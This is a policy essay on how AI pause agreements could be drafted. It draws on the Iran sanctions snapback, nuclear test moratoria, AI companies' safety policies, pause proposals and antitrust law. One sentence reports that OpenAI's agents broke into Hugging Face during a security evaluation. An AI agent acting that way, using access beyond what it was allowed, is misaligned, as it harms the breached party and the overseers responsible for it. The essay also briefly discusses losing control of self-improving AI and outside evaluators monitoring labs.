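Iran, Russia and China deny that snapback took effect, partly on the grounds that the E3 had forfeited the right to use it. In December 2026 an Iranian envoy to the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, said that a party in material breach "cannot invoke rights under that same legal instrument" (PressTV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026)). He accused the E3 of repeatedly failing to meet their own commitments and of supporting the attacks on Iran. The argument resembles the one the E3 had used against the United States in 2020. It is weaker against countries that stayed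 in the deal, but the text did not specify whether a party that stays but falls short of its commitments keeps its rights.

They also object to the procedure, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that the process had to start with a referral under the deal's dispute procedure. According to the secretary-general's report for the United Nations (2025), the E3 answered that they had activated that procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this at the time. The E3 have the better case on the wording, because Resolution 2231 starts the 30-day period at the notice. Still, it is awkward for them to rely on a dispute opened more than five years earlier to show that they first tried to settle.

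China adds that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on snapback (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). This is the weakest objection, because the clause was designed to work without a consensus. Russia and China also hold that Resolution 2231 and the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue ended on 18 October 2025. They are right only if snapback failed, because under the resolution both would end on that date unless the sanctions had already been restored.

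The UN Secretariat and most Council members accept the European reading, but they rejected the American one in 2020, which largely explains why the outcomes differed. Russia and China could still weaken the sanctions without winning the legal argument.

### Sanctions without monitors

The Secretariat restored the sanctions list, and the European Union reimposed its own sanctions on 29 September 2025. Further enforcement depended on each government, a UN committee of Council members, and a UN panel of experts that investigates violations.

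Neither body has worked properly. The committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block its decisions. In April 2026 they opposed a US request to update the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute also spread beyond Iran, and by August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing who would lead its committees in 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

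On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The drafters of 2015 had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the mandate of the panel that would monitor them. Snapback therefore failed the test set by Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington, who had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge it by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate the panel.

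With no panel, there is little independent evidence of who obeys the sanctions. The US government broadcaster VOA reports that the United States accuses Russia of repeatedly acquiring Iranian missiles and of delivering attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). After the veto, the United States began to seek a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud (2026), *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The economic effect of the UN sanctions is hard to isolate because US sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade the deal allowed. In August 2025, Davenport predicted that the return of UN sanctions would add little economic pressure.

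An AI agreement could avoid some of this. Few countries make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so a supplier could restore its export controls through its own licensing office, without going through a committee where the violator's allies could block it. If the penalty depends on an outside monitoring body, that body should also return automatically, with its members and budget agreed in advance. Restoring the controls would not recover chips the violator has already received.

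### What did not come back

On paper, snapback tightened the limits on Iran. The restored resolutions order it to suspend all enrichment, while the deal had allowed enrichment up to 3.67 percent. In practice, nobody can check whether Iran is complying. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, and the fate of the 60 percent stockpile remained uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

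Snapback did not cause most of this loss, because Iran had already reduced inspectors' access in 2021 and shut them out of the main sites after the bombing, before the E3 sent their notice. But the restored sanctions did not get the inspectors back in. In September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, which could not agree whether Iran was still on its agenda.

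No clause could remove what Iran had learned from running its centrifuges since 2019. Bombs damaged the plants, but in September 2025 Davenport judged that Iran still had the capacity and materials to resume enrichment. An AI developer that broke a limit on training would likewise keep any better methods it had learned from the forbidden work, even if its rivals cut off its chips, so a penalty has to come before the violator has learned much.

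The snap-back clause provided no automatic way to lift the sanctions it restored. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum in June under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the sanctions would be waived but not permanently ended, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Lifting the restored UN sanctions would take a new Security Council resolution under the ordinary rules, and any permanent member could veto it. Russia and China would also have to vote on lifting sanctions they consider nonexistent. A violator has less reason to comply again if it cannot count on the penalty ending, so a drafter should write the conditions for lifting the penalty into the clause itself.

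Snapback also could not penalize the United States, the country that left the deal first. The only penalty the clause could produce was sanctions on Iran, whoever sent the notice. When the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran could have complained to the Joint Commission, but taking the complaint on to the Security Council would have put its own sanctions relief at risk. Its only remaining remedy was to stop complying, which it did a year later.

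An agreement in which one country limits its training compute and another supplies it with chips would have the same gap if the only penalty were cutting off the chips. The supplier could leave without penalty under the agreement, while the other country would have already slowed its work. To close the gap, the agreement could require the supplier to deliver the chips in advance, in stages, so that the restrained country always holds what it was promised for its restraint so far.

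## Choosing an end date or a renewal: nuclear test moratoria since 1985

Every restraint has a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a decision. A restraint can lapse on a set date unless the parties renew it, last until a trigger occurs, or last until somebody decides to end it. Governments have tried all three with nuclear testing. The most instructive examples are the Soviet moratorium of 1985–87 and the American one that began in 1992 and still continues.

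### Whom each default favours

The default matters most when the parties cannot tell whether restraint is still needed or whether a rival is complying. People who disagree about the evidence will usually also fail to agree on a decision, so the default takes effect.

| Default | If nobody decides anything | Whom unclear evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint lapses on a date unless renewed | Work resumes | Those who want to resume |
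| Restraint lasts until a trigger | Restraint continues | A rival that hides its defection |
| Restraint lasts until someone decides to end it | Restraint continues | Those who want to keep the restraint |

The entry for triggers applies only if the injured party needs proof of a breach. If its own opinion is enough, as in the Iran deal, uncertainty about whether a breach occurred makes it easier for a party that wants to leave to do so.

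Defaults matter most when several parties must agree. Suppose three countries review a pause every three months, and at each review each country has a 90 percent chance of wanting to continue, independently of the others. If renewal must be unanimous, it succeeds 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and the pause has a 28 percent chance of surviving its first four reviews. If ending the pause must be unanimous instead, the same opinions give it a 99.6 percent chance. Real governments look at much the same evidence, so their opinions would be less independent and the gap would be smaller, though still large.

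For a single developer, the gap disappears. If it reviews its own pause every three months and has a 90 percent chance of continuing each time, the pause has a 66 percent chance of surviving four reviews under either default. An end date in a company's own policy therefore does little more than ensure that the review happens.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halted nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The moratorium was due to end less than five months later, but he extended it four times before letting it expire.

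| Soviet announcement | When the halt would end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | 31 December 1985 | The date passed without a test |
| January 1986 | 31 March 1986 | Gorbachev replaced the date with a trigger |
| March 1986 | The first US test after 31 March | The United States tested in April, but the Soviet Union did not |
| May 1986 | 6 August 1986 | The date passed without a test |
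| August 1986 | 1 January 1987 | The moratorium expired |
| December 1986 | The first US test of 1987 | Both countries tested in February |

The end dates had little effect. In his statement of 18 August 1986, printed in German as *Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR* (1986), Gorbachev acknowledged that the moratorium had run out on 6 August. For 12 days the Soviet Union had been free to test under the terms of its own moratorium but had not done so. The January renewal also came after the previous end date had passed. The same government controlled the moratorium and the test site, so passing an end date without a renewal changed nothing until that government wanted to test.

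The trigger was just as loose at first. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised not to test after the end of the month "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains* reports. The White House replied that it would need to test in the near future, so the trigger put no real pressure on the United States, but it let Gorbachev blame Washington when the moratorium ended. After the American test in April, Moscow declared itself no longer bound by the moratorium (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*). It renewed the moratorium in May, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

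By December the leadership had decided to resume testing. In a memorandum of 8 December, Zaykov, Chebrikov and colleagues (1986), a group that included the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, proposed resuming after the first American test of 1987. The attached draft resolution gave the defence ministry a week to submit plans for the 1987 tests. The Soviet government then warned publicly that it would resume after the next US test, but offered to stop again if Washington did the same (*Soviet N-tests to resume*).

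The United States tested in early February, and Gorbachev said that he was no longer bound. The first Soviet test followed about three weeks later, on 26 February. A party that knows roughly when its restraint will end can prepare in advance, so it can restart faster than one whose restraint is ended by an unexpected trigger.

### What the moratorium gained

The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet moratorium. In August 1986 Gorbachev challenged President Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit later that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, but no such treaty followed.

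The moratorium did get publicity. FBIS (1986), a US government service that analysed foreign media, judged that the August extension seemed designed mainly for Western critics of Reagan's refusal. It also noted that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public, and that he might be under pressure to resume testing. By December, the newspaper report on the coming resumption pointed to concern in the Soviet armed forces that the political rewards no longer justified the military setbacks.

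Those setbacks may have been small at the start. The British newsletter *Soviet Analyst* reported a NATO view that the Soviet Union had finished the tests for two new missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, before the moratorium began. NATO governments had an obvious interest in playing down the moratorium, but the account is plausible. An AI developer could likewise pause just after finishing a large training run. Such a pause would barely delay the developer's work until the next run was due, so its first few months would be weak evidence of how long the developer would keep it up.

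More usefully, the Soviet Union also gave foreign monitors access during the moratorium. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reports that before testing resumed, the Soviet authorities told the American scientists to keep their equipment off for at least three days. In 1990 the American and Soviet governments ratified two older treaties limiting the size of tests, with new provisions for checking compliance, though it is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed to this.

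### The American law of 1992

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, and France suspended testing in April 1992. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less need for new warheads. Congress responded with section 507 of Public Law 102-377, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992.

The law combined an end date with a trigger. It banned all US tests until 1 July 1993, then allowed at most 15, under conditions, until 30 September 1996. After that it banned underground tests unless a foreign state tested, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted" (govinfo, the US government's archive of official texts). Lifting the ban required no presidential finding or vote in Congress.

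President Clinton used none of the 15 tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt to September 1994 and added that if another country tested, he would order preparations for a US test and ask Congress to approve it. China tested on 5 October 1993. This met Clinton's condition but not the law's release clause, which counted only foreign tests after 30 September 1996. Clinton ordered the preparations but did not test, and he later extended the halt again.

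China and France both finished testing in 1996, before the cut-off. India tested on 11 May 1998 and Pakistan on 28 May. By the wording of the law, India's test lifted the American ban, which had been in force for 19 months. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States did not respond to any of these tests with one of its own.

The trigger was easy to observe, since India and Pakistan announced their tests, but it was a poor guide to whether the United States had lost anything. The American arsenal was far ahead of India's, so an Indian test gave the United States no military reason to resume testing. An AI agreement that released everyone as soon as any developer exceeded a limit would have the same fault, because a small company far behind the frontier could end the restraint for all the leading ones. The drafter should tie the trigger to rivals close enough to overtake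 the parties to the agreement.

The clause also had no way to restore the ban once other countries stopped testing. Congress rewrote the section in 2013 but kept the old sentence, and PolicyRisk's copy of the current code still contains it. The ban is therefore still written into United States law, although its exception took effect in 1998.

### Why the right to resume went unused

The American halt to nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, for most of that time as a matter of policy rather than law. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes it as a voluntary moratorium under which the country has kept the ability to test.

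The United States has not resumed nuclear testing partly because, since 1993, a programme of experiments and simulation has maintained confidence in its existing warheads without test explosions. It also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force, but resuming tests would still have harmed the country diplomatically.

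The halt also protected an American advantage. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests by 1992, more than any other country. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. A leader has little use for a release clause while its rivals are also holding back, but this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI developer whose rivals keep training.

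In May 2020 press reports indicated that officials in the first Trump administration had discussed an explosive test. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. Energy secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still called the restraint of 1992 "temporary".

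By early December 2026 there was no public report of an American nuclear explosion. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that looks after US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the aim was to get better at detecting "decoupled" tests, which China is alleged to conduct in secret. In a decoupled test, the explosion takes place in a large cavity, which muffles the shock. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pushing for the US and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites.

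"A nuclear test" is a less clear trigger than it looked in 1998. If testing "on an equal basis" means matching what rivals do, the United States has to know whether China is testing and how large the explosions are, but a muffled test hides both.

### Would an AI pause ever end?

Some opponents of an AI pause fear that a temporary one would last for decades, and the American testing moratorium seems to support them. One version of this fear concerns money, and another concerns politics.

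The financial argument comes from wolajacy, who claims that a pause would break the momentum of investment and bring on a long slump, because the only other force driving AI forward is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. The post treats this as a disaster because it ranks never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Katja Grace had published the opposing view 20 days earlier, on 10 November 2026. She compares people who worry that AI development will never restart to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks this worry assumes that people today are much more capable of acting than people in the future will be. She also thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little.

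The two may disagree less than they seem to, because development could still restart after a long slump. Suppose a pause cut spending on compute to a tenth. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the smaller budget would buy as much compute as the old one after about 8.3 years (2.5 × log₂ 10). The wait would probably be longer, since AI spending now pays for much of the progress in chips. Still, the estimate suggests that wolajacy's mechanism would delay AI by a decade or so. Someone who expects AI to save lives would consider that a great loss, while someone who expects it to be lethal would find it quite tolerable.

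Matthew Barnett made the political argument in 2023. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but thought there was a considerable chance that society would in practice impose an indefinite ban. His precedents included the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes, which governments may never lift. He also worried about how much power a global authority would need to enforce a lasting ban on AI.

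Grace's point about forgetting does not answer this, because nobody has forgotten how to edit an embryo's genes or that nuclear tests were possible. The American record supports Barnett to the extent that a restraint described as temporary lasted long after its legal basis had gone, because testing had come to seem abnormal.

Even so, it is a weak guide to AI. Nuclear tests earn no revenue, their military value to the United States had fallen, and they had a substitute. A frontier model can earn a great deal of money, and a company that stops training has no obvious substitute for the next model. Countries that badly wanted nuclear weapons still tested after 1996. The Soviet Union, whose rival kept testing, gave up its moratorium after less than 19 months. If some rivals kept racing during an AI pause, its most likely failure would be ending too soon. Barnett's worry applies more to a worldwide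 ban that is well enforced and popular.

### What an end date can do

An end date can help with wolajacy's worry if investors believe it. A company that will be allowed to train again in six months has a reason to keep its lenders informed and its data centres under construction. But investors will also consider whether the pause will be renewed. If a six-month pause has a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it lasts five years on average, and investors would be right to treat it as a five-year pause. Limiting the number of renewals in advance would make the end date more believable, although the parties that set the limit could agree to remove it.

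An end date counters the political drift towards permanence by making supporters of restraint win the argument again each time it arrives. That may not be hard. The US national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, ends each year unless the president renews it, and presidents have done so for more than four decades. An end date also cannot make resuming tests acceptable to voters. Under the 1992 law, the United States became free to test again in 1998, but it did not do so.

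The main danger of an end date is that it arrives before the work is safe, so someone with Grace's priorities might prefer restraint that lasts until a decision to lift it. Someone must then be able to make that decision. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects international green-lighting to be much harder to set up, because countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge each other's safety. A treaty that creates the halt but leaves the approval body for later could therefore become permanent by accident, even if every country were willing to resume, because they would have no accepted way to agree that it is safe.

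The same gap affects pauses that depend on what rivals do. Lifland proposes that the United States pause now and resume only if talks on a deal with China fail and China seems determined to race. But talks can go on for years without clearly failing, and a country that is catching up has an incentive to keep talking. Irving concedes that conditional pauses also require companies to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they are not used to doing. A date helps because it is easier to tell whether rivals have joined by, say, 1 June than whether they have refused to join. If they have not joined by then, restraint lapses.

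The formula for lost lead gives the longest term that a developer can afford to offer in this way. If no rival joins, the developer falls behind throughout the term and then during its restart. If it is prepared to lose *L* months of lead, and keeps a share *f* of its normal speed:

longest term = *L* / (1 − *f*) − restart time

A developer that works at half speed, can restart in half a month and will risk one month of lead can offer a term of 1.5 months, or up to two months if it prepares the restart before the end date. The developer from the earlier example that had dismantled its capacity, with *f* at 0.2 and a four-month restart, cannot offer any term, because it would lose 3.2 months of lead during the restart alone.

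An end date also leaves open how fast the work resumes. If every limit ends on the same day, developers can all immediately use the compute that built up during the pause to start much larger training runs. Carlsmith lists this build-up, known as an overhang, among the ways restraint could do harm. Raising the permitted compute in steps over several months would reduce the jump, but the parties would have to agree on the steps before the pause begins, because once the limit has lapsed, any developer that wants to go faster can refuse them.

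## Conditions in AI company policies, pause proposals and draft treaties

No treaty yet limits frontier AI, so the conditions in force today are those that AI companies have written into their own safety policies. Each company interprets its own policy and can change it. OpenAI and Anthropic both state how a rival's conduct would change their own. OpenAI promises certain safeguards but may loosen them if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones. Anthropic makes no general promise to slow down, but commits to doing so in some cases if its rivals are far behind or are being careful themselves.

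### OpenAI's permission to loosen safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision.

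OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for the adjustment. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Anyone can observe the trigger, a release, but OpenAI decides whether the system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. The clause lets OpenAI offer a model with weaker protection than it had promised, rather than ending a pause.

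The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the rival has behaved worst. If criminals can already use an unprotected model to plan cyberattacks, a second model with weak safeguards adds little danger. That reasoning fails for models that might act against their own developers' wishes, because two such models are more dangerous than one, whatever rivals have released. A drafter who wants a clause like this should limit it to safeguards against misuse. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard, because the others could all lower their safeguards to just above that developer's.

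The clause may not last. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework by August. On 1 September OpenAI still used the framework to place its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for documenting safety before it continued any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

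### Anthropic's commitments when it leads

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic had also promised to plan financially for such a pause. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

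Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can delay Anthropic's work both concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress had doubled and the automation of research was a plausible cause. A steady pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

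If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. Under a release clause, the delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The other commitment applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay its own work until it can. (The appendix also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safety measure where that would cost no more than it cost the competitor, but not necessarily to any delay.)

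If Anthropic had three close rivals, two careful and one reckless, neither of its commitments to delay would apply, because it would not be clearly ahead and not all of its competitors would be careful. A single careless company can therefore release Anthropic from both commitments. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

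The wording also makes restraint harder to start than to stop. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but the delay ends as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. Clear evidence will be scarce while the leading US companies are as close together as Amodei believes, so the commitment would probably apply only after an unusual breakthrough.

Anthropic does not put a number on "significant", although the number determines when a pause should end. Suppose it leads by six months, halts completely and treats any lead above two months as significant. By the simple formula for lost lead, the halt should end after four months. If Anthropic notices a month late that its lead has fallen to two months, and then needs half a month to restart, it will be only half a month ahead when it is back at full speed. With the same delays, a company that wants to be two months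 ahead at that point would have to set the threshold at three and a half months.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of its staff, approves the relevant development decisions and decides how to interpret the policy. That officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It also regularly publishes partly redacted reports on the risks of its models. But the appendix on competitors doesn't require Anthropic to announce when it concludes that it is in the lead or that it no longer is. OpenAI's clause is better on this point because it requires a public acknowledgement.

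### Offers to pause if others do

Anthropic has also offered, less formally, to join a pause. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how much of the company's research its models now do. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Favaro and Clark fear that people could lose control of AI systems that design their own successors, and they would like the world to have the option to pause.

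Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic would "expect" to slow down or pause temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably stopped, and if developers had systems for verifying that others had done so. This is a forecast of the company's behaviour, and it depends on inspection methods that nobody has built yet. Favaro and Clark concede that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". They also write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they do not propose answers.

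An offer to stop training if others stop can also fail when everyone is sincere. If each of two companies waits for the other to go first, both keep training. Treaties commonly avoid this by coming into force only after a set number of countries have ratified them. AI developers could do the same by signing a pause agreement that takes effect two weeks after the last of, say, four named companies has signed, so no company would fall behind by signing early.

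Three months later Amodei split the problem into parts that Anthropic could and could not handle alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
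3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The rest depends on what others do. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he wants to gain that time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

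The embedded evaluators are the most useful part for anyone drafting a snap-back clause. Someone who works inside a company every day can tell within days whether it has stopped training, which sharply reduces the time needed to detect a defection. But evaluators embedded at Anthropic reassure its rivals without giving it any information about them, so Anthropic gains protection only once its rivals admit evaluators too. According to Mowshowitz's account of Amodei's second essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his proposed principles for legislation, along with a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

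OpenAI has since proposed limits that depend on safeguards rather than on what a rival does. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past each of a series of capability thresholds. The checks would begin with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would judge progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has not proposed an exact threshold or a way to pass the check. If companies applied the same rule consistently, a developer that stopped at a threshold would know that its rivals had to stop there too, but it would still need a way to find out whether they had.

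### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

An agreement among several companies to pause AI development might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition (the "rule of reason"). They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them ("per se"), and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause agreed between rival developers would look much like an agreement to limit output, because each company would be promising the others to hold back new models.

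Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more charitable to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers must still consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

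The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The most detailed scheme is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume work once the models meet set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assigns each a different level of legal risk.

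| Version | How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Little |
| Collective agreement | Developers commit to one another | High, because a court might condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts separately with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
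| Law | A statute requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Largely disappears |

An effective pause needs commitments, notices, verification and consequences for defection, but each of these helps a plaintiff prove that the competitors had an agreement and what its terms were. A vaguer pause would carry less legal risk but would be easier to cheat on.

Penalty snap-backs look especially risky between companies, since competitors would be punishing a rival for producing too much. A release clause in a company's own policy is safer, because a company needs nobody's agreement to resume its own work. Such a policy might still cause trouble if several companies published matching promises to pause when the others did and then all stopped in the same week, because a plaintiff could argue that the promises amounted to an agreement among competitors to stop.

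Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue antitrust guidance on when they would assess a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Guidance would help, but it would not bind the state attorneys general. A law requiring developers to stop would protect companies better, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone, but Felstead considers it the least likely remedy in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. Amodei reaches a similar view from inside the industry, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

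### Pausing alone, with a way back

A company that pauses by itself avoids the antitrust problem, and Irving has the most developed proposal for doing so safely. In his design, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research, which may mean only its frontier training runs or also its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company. Later it works with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it more compatible with their work. If others do not follow, the developer resumes training.

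Irving was answering Alexander, who had argued three days earlier against a view he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Under SURA, AI companies worried about safety must stop even if their rivals don't, their worried employees should quit, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if other countries race on. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He fears that SURA would wreck the fallback, Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can and then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would do their safety research during the pause because they could then use AI systems just short of superintelligence to help.

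Irving objects that Alexander is attacking a strawman. Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for what happens if the race continues, whereas under a conditional pause the company would go back to work. Alexander's fallback also contains a release clause, since its pause ends when less careful rivals are about to catch up. This fallback is close to what Anthropic commits to do if it is in the lead.

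The two therefore differ mainly over when to pause. Irving would pause now to find out whether others follow, while Alexander would save the lead for when it allows the most useful research. The lead that Irving's experiment would use up is fairly easy to estimate. A developer that works at half speed for two months and restarts in half a month loses 1.25 months if nobody follows. If it began with a three-month lead, it would have 1.75 months left for Plan C. That leaves room for one attempt, but a second failure would reduce the lead to half a month. Whether one attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely rivals are to respond, and there is little evidence on that. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all developers to pause for six months and none did, but no leading company had stopped first.

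Irving also disputes that companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one, arguing that they would have to act on ambiguous evidence. Suppose that one rival stops pretraining but speeds up its other research, another promises to stop after its current run, and a third announces talks with the government. The company that paused has to decide whether any of them has followed its example. Letting each company define its own pause makes this harder to judge, because the pauses will all differ.

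The company could decide most of this beforehand. It might announce that it will stop all training runs above a stated amount of compute for two months, and resume on a named day unless at least two of four named rivals have stopped runs of that size and let an outside evaluator confirm it. A rival that had only promised to stop would not count. This rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, for instance if a rival joins a week late. The company could allow itself one short extension for such cases if it says so at the start.

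Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, criticises Alexander on different grounds. He agrees that a global pause is the best outcome, that it may well not happen, and that Plan C therefore matters, but he thinks the two plans compete less than Alexander suggests. Extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, he says, but he expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

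Mowshowitz is probably right that a moderate pause does Plan C little harm. Plan C only works if the leading companies stop when the time comes, despite close competitors and a great deal of money at stake. A company that had already stopped for two months would have shown that it could. The case is much weaker for a mass resignation of safety-minded staff, which might leave the lead with people who have no intention of using it for safety.

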